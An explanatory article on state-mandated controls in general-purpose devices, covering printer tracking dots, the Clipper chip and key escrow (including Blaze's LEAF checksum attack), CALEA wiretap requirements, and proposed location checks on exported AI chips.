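# Government-mandated controls built into general-purpose devices

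## Built-in controls, how states require them, and three views of the record

A built-in control is a function that a manufacturer places in a device because a state wants it there, and that reveals, records or blocks something the user does. Since the 1980s governments have sought such controls in telephones, copiers, printers, televisions, routers, personal computers and cars. Some spread without buyers' knowledge, and others disappeared within a few years. The US Congress is now close to requiring location checks for exported processors that train artificial intelligence (AI), and some writers are asking what should happen if ordinary laptops and phones become able to do the same work. The older cases are the main evidence on how such requirements turn out.

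Many colour laser printers add a pattern of yellow dots, each less than a millimetre across, to every page they print. BetaNews' *EFF: Your Printer is Watching You* (2005) reported that a team led by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights organisation, decoded the dots from one line of Xerox printers in October 2005. According to EFF's *Tiny Dots Show Where and When You Made Your Print*, the dots gave the date and time of printing and the printer's serial number. The US Secret Service, which investigates counterfeiting, admitted that the dots resulted from a deal with selected manufacturers. By 2017, EFF thought that all recent commercial colour laser printers probably left some kind of tracking code, though not always in yellow dots.

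The US National Security Agency designed the Clipper chip to encrypt telephone calls while letting law enforcement decrypt them. AT&T was the only company to build a commercial product around it. Matt Blaze, a cryptographer who worked at AT&T at the time, recalls in *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)* that the government promised to buy a significant quantity of the devices at over $1,000 each. The government became the only major customer, and most of its units sat unopened in storage for more than ten years. Crypto Museum's *Clipper Chip* dates the announcement to 1993 and the end of the scheme to 1996 at the latest.

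The government wanted both the printer dots and the Clipper chip for police work, but it compelled nobody to install either. It persuaded AT&T by promising purchases and reached a deal with the printer companies. Legal force therefore cannot explain why the dots spread and Clipper did not. The two controls differ in almost everything else. The dots do not interfere with printing, whereas Clipper compromised the secrecy that people buy an encrypting telephone for.

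### Three kinds of control

The words "because a state wants it there" exclude much security hardware, such as Apple's Secure Enclave, a module in iPhones and MacBooks that ensures only legitimate firmware and operating systems run on the device. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, presents the module as the good counterpart to Clipper. But Apple sells it as protection for the customer, so its success is weak evidence of how buyers respond to a function that serves someone else. The subject is also limited to general-purpose devices, which are products sold to the public for many uses, most of them unrelated to the control. That includes a sensor in every new car that can stop it from being driven, but not a breath-test lock that a court orders for one convicted driver.

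Some controls give somebody other than the user access to what the user says, sends or does. The familiar example is lawful interception, in which a communications carrier wiretaps on a valid legal order. A carrier can do this reliably only if its network has a place to tap. Key escrow does the equivalent for encrypted traffic by keeping a copy of the encryption key with a third party, so that the state can decrypt the traffic under legal authority. Location verification reveals much less. It is a technical check that a chip is in or near the place where it is permitted to be. A server sends the chip a message and times the reply, which sets a maximum distance between the two.

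Other controls leave a record for later without interfering at the time. Printer dots do this. Some researchers also want meters in AI accelerators that would count the arithmetic operations each chip performs. AI accelerators, such as the graphics processing units (GPUs) in data centres, are processors designed to train and run AI models.

The remaining kind of control stops a device from doing something. According to *Identity Document and banknote security forensics* (2019), a survey of document security, most scanners, copiers and desktop publishing programs fail to reproduce a banknote when they detect a pattern of five small circles on it. A car that locks out an impaired driver is another example. The corresponding proposal for AI chips is offline licensing, under which a chip uses up a licence as it works, then slows down or switches off when the licence runs out.

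A chip that records how it is used needs little modification to refuse some uses. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), drawing on an analysis by the RAND research institute, notes that Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU, already has counters for operations, memory accesses and power consumption. Additional logic could keep those counts below a maximum set by a licence, so the chip would refuse work beyond that limit. A refusal can be a false positive, in which a control acts against someone who did nothing it was meant to stop. The user notices this at once, as when a sober driver's car will not start. It also matters who decides what is refused. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) distinguishes fixed rules in the hardware from discretionary mechanisms, which an authority could use to restrict particular users' chips arbitrarily.

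### How a state gets a control installed

A mandate is a binding requirement set by statute, agency rule or licence. The Chip Security Act, a 2025 US bill against the smuggling of AI chips, would combine a statute with an agency decision. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the Secretary of Commerce up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that go abroad. The phrase is broad. The US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) already listed on-site audits and periodic certifications by a US company alongside ping-based location checks, so such a law could take full effect without adding anything to a chip. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, congressional leaders had cleared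 the bill by early December 2026 for inclusion in the annual defence act, which Congress had yet to pass.

An agency can also make a rule under its existing powers. This avoids a new vote in the legislature, but a court may find that those powers do not cover the device, which was the central issue in the dispute over copy protection in digital televisions. Another method is equipment certification. Radio equipment must be approved before anyone may market it, so the approving body can attach conditions, as the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) did with the software in wireless routers. A maker that ignores the conditions cannot lawfully market its device, and the state does not have to deal with individual users.

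Governments can also influence manufacturers through their revenue, using purchasing and export licensing. A government order can pay for a first production run, as with Clipper, but it cannot make anyone else buy the product. Under export licensing, the state offers manufacturers access to foreign markets in return for building in a control. CNAS recommended that the Department of Commerce define security and governance features and exempt exported chips that have them from new restrictions. The department had invited similar proposals in October 2023.

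Informal agreements with manufacturers leave the least evidence. Documents that EFF obtained under freedom-of-information law suggested that all major makers of colour laser printers had secretly agreed with governments to keep their output traceable, but ten years after breaking the Xerox code EFF still did not know whether that was correct. It can also be hard to tell an agreement from a company's own decision under pressure. The Chip Security Act was not yet law when Nvidia announced, on 30 November 2026, that it would require some overseas cloud providers to use a tool that verifies which chips they have and where. Its chief executive was due to face senators days later. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* describes the measure as part of the company's work with Congress and the administration.

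### Four tests of success

People who say that a control worked or failed may mean any of four things. The control may have been adopted, meaning that makers put it into products that people went on to use. It may have lasted, meaning here that makers were still putting it into new devices ten years after its introduction. It may have done its job, such as catching counterfeiters or keeping chips out of a forbidden country. It may have caused harm through false positives, security holes, cost or lost privacy.

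Printer dots show how much the answers can differ. The dots easily pass the test of adoption, and they lasted. The 2019 survey traces Xerox's use of the technique to 1984, and EFF judged in 2017 that new printers still carried codes. EFF's method can show that a page carries dots, but not that any dot ever led to a counterfeiter. The Secret Service has said that it uses the information only in counterfeiting investigations, which describes the purpose but not the results. EFF's lawyers argued that the dots make it easier for governments to find out who wrote dissident pamphlets, and that no law prevented the US government from abusing the information. Sales figures would not reflect that harm because, as EFF complained, the printer companies did not tell their customers about the tracking. Long survival is good evidence that a control is cheap and easy to overlook, but poor evidence that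 it is useful.

### Three views of the record

Many cryptographers and digital-rights groups hold the security view that built-in controls weaken devices and buyers therefore reject them. Nvidia, which has a commercial interest in the matter, holds it too. Its August 2025 post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* calls Clipper a policy and technical failure because government access created a central point of attack and undermined users' confidence.

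The supplier view is that a narrow, cheap control lasts if a few suppliers can install it for everyone. Advocates of controls on AI chips reason this way. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) stress that a handful of companies dominate the design and manufacture of these chips, and that high-end data-centre AI chips made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced as of 2023.

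According to the political view, legal authority, visible burden on users and access to foreign markets decide the outcome more than engineering does. Both supporters and opponents of controls draw on this view. Walker (1994), the president of a computer-security firm and a former National Security Agency employee, used the point about foreign markets against Clipper when he told a Senate subcommittee that US export controls on cryptography were hurting the country's economic interests. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander uses the point about user burden to support chip controls, comparing them to the rules for factories that make addictive medicines, which barely affect people who do not make, sell or take the drugs.

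Each view can explain why the printer dots and the Clipper telephone had different outcomes. On the security view, buyers tolerated the dots because they were never told about them. On the supplier view, the difference is that the printer makers acted together, while only AT&T adopted Clipper and customers could do without it. On the political view, it is that printer owners never saw the burden, while Clipper was publicly controversial from the start. Two cases are too few to show which of these factors was responsible.

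### Controls in every processor

A universal compute control would be required in all processors of any significance, not only in AI accelerators. Current bills stop well short of that. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, supporters of the Chip Security Act insist that it covers data-centre GPUs but not consumer or gaming GPUs. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, plans a stricter bill, also aimed at advanced processors, that would require each one to verify a licence before connecting.

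The wider idea arises because a given AI capability requires less and less computing. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the requirement shrinks by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At those rates, a thousandfold fall would take between about twenty months and a little over six years. The paper concludes that governance through computing hardware would probably become infeasible if a single consumer GPU could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Consumer machines can already run many advanced models, and *Small models, big threats* (2026) gives the example of MacBooks, whose chips US export controls do not cover. But running a model takes far less computing than training it, so this supports controls on laptops only if the aim is to police use. O'Gara and colleagues would exempt non-AI chips and perhaps gaming GPUs, but they concede that many of their proposals would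 no longer suffice if training dangerous models on consumer devices became practical.

The closest thing to a worked-out universal control is a contingency in Plan A, a 2026 proposal for the United States and China to regulate AI chips jointly. According to Astral Codex Ten's summary, training one frontier model on consumer hardware would take about 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers, which nobody could gather in secret. If production of consumer hardware were on course to roughly double, Plan A would consider a cap-and-trade system, redesigning consumer chips so that they cannot train AI, or both. At present growth rates, that point would come in the mid-2030s.

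Critics and advocates both cite the older cases, either as a warning or as a list of mistakes to avoid. O'Gara and colleagues attribute Clipper's failure to concerns about privacy and technical weakness, and conclude that any monitoring of AI hardware needs strong protection against government abuse. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, says in *The Chip Security Act*, its reply to Nvidia, that the bill explicitly forbids backdoors and kill switches. The point about kill switches is fair, since Infobae also reports that the act would show where chips are without allowing anyone to disable them. The same defence would not apply to Foster's licence, which is a control that blocks use.

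Advocates of the wider step face a further difficulty. Most of the older cases concern goods that households and offices buy, so they resemble a control in every laptop more than a check on a $40,000 data-centre chip. Accelerator controls are narrow because they cover a tiny share of all chips, and a universal control would lose that narrowness.

The cases, in the order in which they began:

- 1984 onwards: identification marks on the output of colour copiers and laser printers.
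- 1993: the Clipper chip and key escrow for telephone encryption.
- 1994: the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), on wiretap capability in US telephone networks.
- Mid-1990s onwards: banknote detection in copiers, scanners and image editors.
- 2003: the broadcast flag, an FCC rule on copying digital television.
- 2003 and 2009: China's national wireless encryption standard (WAPI) and its filtering software for new personal computers (Green Dam).
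- 2014: FCC rules on the software in wireless routers.
- 2021: a US statute on impaired-driving detection in new cars.
- 2025: the Chip Security Act and location checks on exported AI chips.

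## The Clipper chip and the view that built-in access weakens devices

The Clipper chip grew out of a product with no built-in control, the TSD-3600D, which AT&T announced in 1992. This box fitted between the base and handset of an ordinary telephone and encrypted calls to anyone with a matching box. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) describes how the two boxes digitized speech, agreed on a fresh key over the line and encrypted the call with the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the official US cipher. Each box then displayed a four-character code derived from the key. If the callers read their codes aloud and the codes matched, nobody was intercepting the call by using a different key with each side.

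Officials worried that criminals would use AT&T's boxes to defeat wiretaps. According to Blaze, the National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly drew up an alternative that left law enforcement a way in, and the government persuaded AT&T to use it in place of DES. AT&T recalled the original model. But the chip may not have been only a hurried response. Podesta, then President Clinton's staff secretary, told a working group on digital privacy in July 1993 that the government had awarded the contract for the chip's logic design in late 1991, and that its cipher came from more than ten years of government work. Either officials knew of AT&T's plans well before the announcement, or they were already building an escrow chip and AT&T's box gave them a reason to release it.

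### Export licences and government orders

No US law limited how strongly Americans could encrypt their own calls, but federal rules treated encryption products as munitions, and manufacturers needed a State Department licence to sell them abroad. According to *It Came From Planet Clipper* (Froomkin, 1996), a legal study of the dispute, officials generally approved keys of up to 40 bits and refused longer ones, except for favoured uses such as banking. The rules also affected the home market, because many software companies did not want to maintain a strong version for Americans and a weak one for everybody else. They sold the weak one everywhere, and Windows 95 came with no encryption.

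Blaze calls these rules the stick, and the carrot was Clipper. The Clinton administration announced it in April 1993 as strong encryption that companies could build into their products and, as Blaze recalls, still export freely. The initial offer was narrower. In the White House's *Public Encryption Management* (1993), officials expected to license exports case by case, for US companies protecting their own communications abroad, and promised only to review the possibility of wider sales.

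To justify escrow, the administration argued that police had rarely encountered encryption on wiretaps because it was expensive and awkward to use, and that cheap products would soon change this. Podesta argued that the alternative, breaking every cipher suspects might use, would be expensive and might be too slow for live wiretaps. Use of Clipper was voluntary, and he conceded that people intent on avoiding wiretaps would buy something else or encrypt their calls twice. But he expected the great majority to choose Clipper because it would be secure, convenient and easy to find.

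Congress had given the executive branch no power to control private encryption or to set up an escrow system. Froomkin describes how the administration used its purchasing power instead. The White House announced that the Attorney General would buy several thousand of the devices with money from forfeited assets. Anyone who wanted to speak securely with a government office would then have a reason to buy the same equipment, and bulk orders might lower the price until products without escrow could not compete. In its *Statement of the Press Secretary* (1994), issued that February, the White House said it was carrying out the recommendations of its encryption review. A federal standard for escrowed telephone encryption took effect the same year. The plan failed because hardly anyone outside the government bought the telephones.

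### How the police could decrypt a call

Clipper used Skipjack, an NSA-designed cipher with an 80-bit key. DES keys have 56 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys that an eavesdropper must try, so a search for a Skipjack key covers 2^24, or about 16.8 million, times as many keys. The NSA kept Skipjack secret partly so that no one could build it into a product without escrow.

At the start of a call the two chips agreed on a session key, which they used for that call only. Each chip then sent a Law Enforcement Access Field (LEAF), a block of 128 bits that it assembled from three items:

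- a 32-bit identifier, which was the chip's serial number;
- the 80-bit session key, encrypted with a unit key that belonged to that chip alone;
- a 16-bit checksum, a short number that the chip calculated from the other data so that a receiver could detect a false or altered field.

The chip encrypted the whole 128-bit block with the family key, which was the same in every Clipper chip. An outsider who recorded the call therefore saw the block as meaningless bits.

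The manufacturer burned the unit key into the chip. Two escrow agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and a division of the Treasury, each supplied a random 80-bit number, and the unit key was the exclusive-or of the two: a 1 wherever the numbers differed and a 0 wherever they agreed. Either number alone was useless, because for every possible unit key there is some second number that would produce it. To decrypt a call, the police had to go through these steps:

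1. Obtain a court order for the wiretap and record the encrypted call, including the LEAF.
2. Decrypt the LEAF with the family key, which reveals the serial number and the session key, still encrypted.
3. Send the serial number and proof of authority to both escrow agencies, and receive one half of the unit key from each.
4. Combine the halves and use the unit key to decrypt the session key.
5. Use the session key to decrypt the call.

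Froomkin points out that anyone holding a telephone's unit key, including police who obtained it to decrypt one call, could decrypt every later call on that telephone and hear both parties. Podesta promised systems that would destroy the keys when a surveillance order expired. But the safeguards were executive procedures that no statute backed, so an administration could change them at any time, perhaps without telling the public. The Attorney General's procedures also stated that they created no substantive rights for people whose communications the government intercepted.

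### The 16-bit checksum

Most early critics asked why anyone should trust the government with the keys or how the secret cipher worked. Blaze asked what stopped a user from encrypting with Skipjack and leaving out the LEAF, a question he could test. The NSA lent him samples of Tessera, a plug-in computer card whose chip included all of Clipper's functions. He could write software that sent data straight to the chip and examined its output, which the AT&T telephone did not allow.

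The chips enforced escrow by refusing to decrypt anything until they had received a valid LEAF. When Blaze inverted a single bit of a genuine LEAF, the chip rejected it. It also rejected a LEAF from an earlier session key. But the receiving chip did not have the sender's serial number or unit key, so it could not check the parts of the LEAF that mattered to the police, including whether the encrypted session key was real. Its test of validity therefore depended on the checksum.

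For any identifier and encrypted session key, which together make up 112 bits, only one of the 2^16 = 65,536 possible checksums is correct. Encrypting the block with the family key only rearranges the possible fields, so on average one in 65,536 random 128-bit strings will still pass. Someone who wants to cheat can feed random strings to their own chip until it accepts one, then send that string instead of the genuine LEAF. This takes 65,536 attempts on average, with about a 63% chance of success within that number. The accepted string has a valid checksum but almost certainly contains meaningless data in place of the session key.

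Blaze's method defeated the government's access without breaking Skipjack, exposing the family key, opening the escrow databases or making it easier for strangers to listen to honest users. A false LEAF works only for the current session key and starting value, so a user has to search for a new one each time. At an assumed 20 attempts a second, the average search would take about 55 minutes, which is tolerable for a stored file but too slow for a telephone call. According to Froomkin, both telephones on a call also sent a LEAF containing the same session key, so police who obtained the honest party's unit key could still decrypt the conversation. With email, only the sender's chip produced a LEAF, so one dishonest device was enough to block access.

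The finding is therefore better evidence that determined users could evade escrow than that escrow endangered everyone else. It still embarrassed the government, which had justified the scheme by the need to eavesdrop on criminals. *The New York Times* put the story at the top of its front page. NIST (1994) responded that key escrow was voluntary and still the only technology of its kind.

### The argument against any system of access

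A stronger version of the security view does not depend on mistakes in Clipper. In May 1997 eleven cryptographers and computer scientists, Blaze among them, published a report on key recovery, by which they meant any arrangement that gives a third party access to encrypted data. In the second edition, *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, & Trusted Third Party Encryption*, Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (1998) note that most escrow designs had shown weaknesses after their introduction. They argue that the weaknesses come from what governments ask for: access without the user's knowledge, recovery built into all encryption whether or not users benefit, and readable text within about two hours at any time of day. They do not blame incompetence, since the NSA may have been the most advanced cryptographic organisation in the world.

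When a company keeps spare keys for its own files, the people who ask for a key usually know the people who hold it, and the owner learns of the request. The government's requirements keep requests secret from the owner. This removes a safeguard, since the owner has the most reason to notice a fraudulent request.

The two-hour limit also makes fraud easier. A recovery centre would have to verify the officer, the court order, the target and the period of validity, then extract the key, deliver it securely and keep a record. More than 17,000 law enforcement agencies in the United States might make such requests, as might agencies abroad. Criminals can forge paper identification. Electronic identification relies on cryptographic keys, so a thief who obtained one officer's signature key could use it to request many other keys.

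Key recovery also destroys forward secrecy. Two telephones can create a key for one call and erase it afterwards, so that nobody can decrypt a recording of the call, even by later stealing everything the telephones contain. Escrow requires some means of decryption to survive for as long as the police might want it, and a thief could steal it. Splitting keys between agencies, as Clipper did, reduces the risk from a single corrupt employee. According to Abelson and colleagues, it also at least doubles the cost of the agents, and the halves must still be combined quickly at some point that an attacker could target.

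The report also gives a reason to expect that buyers will not pay for such a system. A business may want a spare key to its stored files, because losing the key means losing the files. But it almost never needs the key to a finished call, and if a session key fails during a call, the telephones set up another.

Defenders of key recovery objected that companies were already building such products. Abelson and colleagues replied that those products served narrow uses and that it was not at all clear they would achieve the scale the government wanted. Defenders also argued that the benefits outweighed the costs, and Abelson and colleagues answered that this was for policymakers and the market to judge. Their report makes a strong case that universal access would be costly and dangerous, but it does not address how much the police would gain. Much of the case also depends on a store of keys that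 can open people's communications, and that part would not apply to a control without such a store. This matters for Nvidia's use of Clipper as a warning about AI chips.

Blaze later used wiretap figures as evidence on the benefits of built-in access. US authorities reported 3,194 wiretaps for 2010. They encountered encryption in six, and it did not keep them from the evidence in any of those cases. He inferred that investigators had adapted by taking text or keys from the computers at either end of a conversation. Stewart Baker, the NSA's general counsel from 1992 to 1994, took the opposite view, telling researchers in 2021 that criminals and terrorists were by then exploiting unbreakable mass-market encryption and that the consequences were only beginning to appear.

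Clipper is an imperfect test of whether buyers reject insecure devices, because they had other reasons to refuse it. By the 1990s software could encrypt communications at almost no extra cost, while Clipper required a special chip. Blaze thinks buyers would have refused it for that reason even if its designers had solved the problems of trust and security. The same escrow system fared better when the government was the customer. Froomkin reports that the Defense Department adopted Fortezza, the renamed Tessera card, for its messaging system, with a projected two million users.

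### From key escrow to key recovery

As Clipper faded, the administration sought terms industry would accept. In July 1994 it agreed to work on a voluntary system in which private "trusted third parties" would hold the keys. A 1995 proposal dropped Skipjack and the special hardware, and would have allowed the export of escrowed software with keys of up to 64 bits. Froomkin lists conditions that would have made such software hard to sell. Software makers could not have published their source code for outside experts to check, and their products would have had to block communication with products that lacked escrow. A later draft required every escrow agent to employ someone with a SECRET security clearance.

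In May 1996, the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, published a study that Congress had ordered. The study called escrow an unproven technology that the government should experiment with but not promote aggressively. It opposed any ban on the manufacture, sale or use of encryption inside the United States and recommended relaxing export controls in stages, but not abolishing them.

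That summer the administration renamed its policy "key recovery" and presented it as a way to help people who lose their keys. Vice President Al Gore announced the terms on 1 October 1996. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*, a history of the dispute written for Congress, companies could export products with key recovery using keys of any length. Companies without key recovery could export 56-bit products for two years while they developed it, under six-month licences that lapsed if they made no progress. Searching all 56-bit keys takes 65,536 times as long as searching all 40-bit keys, but in July 1998 a group from EFF broke a 56-bit key for less than $250,000.

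Eleven companies, including Apple and IBM, formed the Key Recovery Alliance the month of Gore's announcement, and its membership later passed fifty. The members' commitment is hard to judge, since Jim Bidzos, whose cryptography company RSADSI belonged to the alliance, wrote in *The New York Times* in September 1997 that key recovery was like handing the government the keys to people's personal and professional lives. The same month, FBI director Louis Freeh told a Senate subcommittee that manufacturers should have to build key recovery into encryption products, including those sold only in the United States. Gore replied that this was the FBI's view and that the administration's policy had not changed.

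The scheme also needed other governments to cooperate, since foreign customers could buy from suppliers that didn't use escrow. In 1997 the 29-member Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) issued guidelines under which national policies "may allow" lawful access to keys or readable text. The Congressional Research Service reads this as neither endorsing nor rejecting escrow, while Marc Rotenberg, who ran the Electronic Privacy Information Center, remembers it as a rejection of the American proposal. The wording supports the Congressional Research Service's reading, but the guidelines still gave the United States no common standard. The European Commission criticized escrow more directly, warning in October 1997 that people who feared monitoring through escrowed keys might stay offline.

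### What ended the policy

Jarvis and Martin, in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, tried to establish which of these pressures mattered most. They requested 55 interviews with people involved in the dispute, and just over 20% consented. The eleven they name include two former NSA officials, an under secretary of commerce, industry lobbyists and privacy campaigners. Between January and March 2021 they asked all the interviewees the same questions by video. They acknowledge that former officials may be unable to discuss secret matters and that people on every side may want to defend their record. The sample also lacks anyone who served in the FBI and anyone from Microsoft, which several interviewees credit with leading the lobbying.

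The study compares four explanations for the decision: public knowledge of cryptography, court cases, conflict in Congress and industry's fear of losing foreign customers. It concludes that the last was decisive. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the administration's inter-agency committee on encryption, called industry the strongest voice and the biggest factor. He remembers officials asking by late 1997 why they were still holding American companies back when foreign companies could supply the same thing. Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist who advised the FBI and supported Clipper, also thought industry played perhaps the largest part in the decision.

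The fear may have mattered more than whether it was accurate. Baker says nobody examined it closely, and suggests that a company selling in Turkey could have deposited the keys there, under the jurisdiction of Turkish courts. Jim Dempsey, a lawyer with a digital-rights group, described the industry's argument as almost immovable whether or not it was true. A 1998 forecast put the export policy's potential cost to the US economy at $35 billion to $96 billion by 2002, but the policy changed before anyone could test the forecast.

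Technical criticism appears in the study as a minor cause. Three interviewees, including Denning, remembered PGP, Phil Zimmermann's free email encryption program, as too hard for ordinary people to use, and McConnell called it background noise in policy circles. Jarvis and Martin also observe that the government was still promoting escrow three years after Blaze's finding, which is evidence against the idea that security concerns changed the government's position. But the industry's argument assumed that foreign customers would distrust a product that US agencies could open. Security concerns may have reached officials as a forecast of lost sales, so the security and commercial explanations are less separate than the study's categories suggest.

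Some interviewees gave more weight to the courts. Three men had challenged the export rules as limits on free speech:

- Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish the source code of Snuffle, a program that turned a hash function, which anyone could export, into a cipher. A federal judge in California ruled in April 1996 that source code is speech. In December she held the export rules unconstitutional, and in August 1997 she ruled the same way on the regulations that had replaced them.
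- Phil Karn applied to export a diskette of source code that had already appeared in a printed book. A judge in Washington dismissed his case in March 1996, and it went back to the lower court after the rules changed.
- Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to teach encryption to classes that included foreign students. Jarvis and Martin report that he won a preliminary injunction in late 1996. The Congressional Research Service does not mention one, and records a July 1998 ruling against a free-speech challenger whom it does not name.

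These cases threatened the export rules, which were the government's main means of promoting escrow, but none concerned escrow itself. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, told the researchers that the rulings were the main reason the policy failed, and that public anger over privacy was behind them. Rotenberg also thought the rulings were influential. Baker believes that privacy groups would have lost alone and won because Silicon Valley joined them. McConnell, by contrast, recalls that briefings to senior officials never treated the cases as material. Jarvis and Martin agree with McConnell, and doubt that George could see the industry's influence from his position.

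Their conclusion depends partly on dating the policy's end to late 1997, and they follow the court cases only to that point. The Congressional Research Service describes a slower retreat. In September 1998 the administration freed 56-bit exports from the key recovery condition, but stronger products for 46 countries still had to give a third party access to keys or text. The administration announced the end of that condition in September 1999 and issued the rules in January 2000. By then a federal appeals court had upheld Bernstein's victory in May 1999, and 257 members of the House had sponsored a bill to loosen export controls.

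If 1999 is the end, the courts and Congress deserve more credit than the study gives them. McConnell's evidence is also less useful for the last two years, since he left the encryption committee in 1997. Congress's role is still uncertain, though. It imposed wiretap duties on telephone carriers in 1994 but never passed a law for or against escrow, and the five committees that considered the 1999 bill produced conflicting versions. The software industry was also lobbying for the bill, so support in Congress partly reflected industry pressure.

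The government remained interested in access after the policy ended. Jarvis and Martin recount that documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, described a programme to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption. In 2007 researchers discovered a flaw in Dual_EC_DRBG, a standard random number generator that RSA's software libraries used by default. In 2013 *The New York Times* reported that classified memos appeared to confirm the NSA had engineered the flaw. If the report is right, this is a better example than Clipper of hidden access weakening a product for its users.

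## Wiretap capability in telephone networks under CALEA

In 1994, while the Clinton administration was promoting Clipper, the US Congress passed the *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (CALEA). The act requires telephone companies to keep their networks able to carry out a wiretap when a court orders one. It became law on 25 October, eighteen months after the White House announced Clipper. Carriers still have to comply with it, and since 2005 it has also applied to companies that provide internet access.

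Police traditionally tapped a telephone by attaching equipment to the wires that ran to it. Call forwarding could divert a call before it reached those wires, and a mobile telephone had none. Federal law already required carriers to help with court-ordered taps, but a carrier could reply that its new equipment made a tap impossible. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act*, CALEA was intended to preserve electronic surveillance despite digital technologies and wireless services. The act therefore required carriers to prepare for wiretaps before they received an order.

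### What carriers must build

The act lists results that a network must achieve and leaves the method to the carrier. A carrier must be able to:

- intercept all the communications of one subscriber, as they happen, without picking up anyone else's;
- supply call-identifying information, meaning the dialling and signalling data that show where each call came from and where it went, if the carrier can reasonably obtain it;
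- hand over both in a format that the agency can send to a place away from the carrier's premises;
- do this unobtrusively, while protecting the privacy of other customers and the secrecy of the tap.

CALEA does not let law enforcement agencies require a particular design from a carrier or manufacturer, or block a new service because it is hard to tap. Its wiretap requirements don't apply to private networks or to "information services", a category that includes stored information, electronic publishing and electronic messaging.

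CALEA does not require a carrier to decrypt a customer's communication unless the carrier provided the encryption and has the information needed to reverse it. Two people using AT&T's original encrypting boxes could therefore have defeated a CALEA tap, because the police would have received an encrypted call they could not decrypt. The administration wanted Clipper to close this gap, but Congress left it open, which kept its wiretap law out of the dispute over key escrow.

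The act authorised $500 million for fiscal years 1995 to 1998 to compensate carriers. An authorisation does not itself provide money, so Congress also wrote rules for a shortfall. The Attorney General could agree to pay the reasonable cost of modifying equipment in service by 1 January 1995. If a carrier asked for payment and the government refused, the equipment counted as compliant until the carrier replaced it or significantly upgraded it. Carriers had to pay to make newer equipment compliant, but they could ask the FCC to find that compliance was not reasonably achievable. The FCC would weigh factors such as telephone rates, privacy and competition. If it agreed with the carrier, the government had to pay the extra cost or treat the carrier as compliant.

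Under these terms, no carrier had to replace a working switch at its own expense. Carriers could add the wiretap function as they replaced old equipment, and the act required manufacturers to supply the necessary features at a reasonable charge.

### From court order to recording

The technical details were left to industry. A carrier that follows a published standard from an industry association counts as meeting the capability requirements, and anyone who thinks the standard deficient can petition the FCC to set a better one. The Telecommunications Industry Association and its partners published the first such standard, J-STD-025, in December 1997. It defines the messages that a carrier sends to an agency during a tap, so that one police system can work with switches from different manufacturers. An interception under it goes through these steps:

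1. The agency obtains a legal order. To listen to calls, it must show a judge probable cause. It can get call data alone more easily, through a pen register, which records the numbers a telephone dials, or a trap-and-trace device, which records the numbers that call it. For these the government certifies that the information is relevant to an investigation.
2. The agency serves the order on the carrier. The carrier's staff enter the target's number, the type of information that the order covers, and the dates on which the tap begins and ends. Engineers call this provisioning. Section 105 of the act requires a carrier employee to intervene before any tap in the carrier's switching premises becomes active, so the police cannot lawfully start one by remote control.
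3. When the target makes or receives a call, the switch connects it as usual and also copies it.
4. A delivery system sends the copy to the agency over two kinds of channel. The call data channel carries a message for each event, such as dialling, answering or hanging up. The call content channel carries the sound, and the carrier uses it only if the order covers content.
5. The agency records what arrives on its own equipment. When the order expires, the carrier removes the tap.

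The FBI complained that J-STD-025 provided too little and asked the FCC for additions, including fuller access to conference calls. Privacy groups objected that the standard gave the location of a mobile phone at the start and end of each call. The FCC ordered several of the FBI's additions in 1999. In 2000, a federal appeals court upheld the location provision in *United States Telecom Association v. FCC* but sent four of the additions back because the FCC had not properly justified them under the act's cost and privacy provisions. The FCC reinstated them in 2002. The dispute delayed full compliance for years but did not threaten the mandate, because both sides accepted that carriers would build some means of tapping.

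### Why CALEA lasted and Clipper did not

Unlike Clipper, CALEA did not need willing buyers. The law applied to all carriers, so telephone subscribers could not switch to one without the tapping function, and the function made no difference to ordinary calls. U.S. subscribers also could not get local service from a foreign company. The fear of losing foreign customers, which did much to end key escrow, was a weak argument against a duty on domestic carriers.

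Switch manufacturers sold abroad, but other governments wanted interception too. An October 2025 draft of the FCC's *Protecting the Nation’s Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025) refers to specifications for lawful interception from 3GPP, the international body that sets standards for mobile networks. A manufacturer that built the function for American carriers could also sell it elsewhere.

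This history fits the political view well, because a binding law replaced persuasion and users saw no burden. It also fits the supplier view, because carriers bought their switches from a few manufacturers, who could install the function for everyone, and the state dealt with companies it already regulated.

The security view is harder to test here, because the evidence for it would come from intrusions rather than sales. CALEA shows that buyers will tolerate built-in access when they cannot see or avoid it, but that does not make the access safe. CALEA also took less from users than Clipper did, because a carrier could already hear any unencrypted call it carried, and the act created no central store of keys, the target that most worried Abelson and colleagues. The danger was that it gave each network a ready means of copying calls in secret.

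### The extension to broadband and internet telephony

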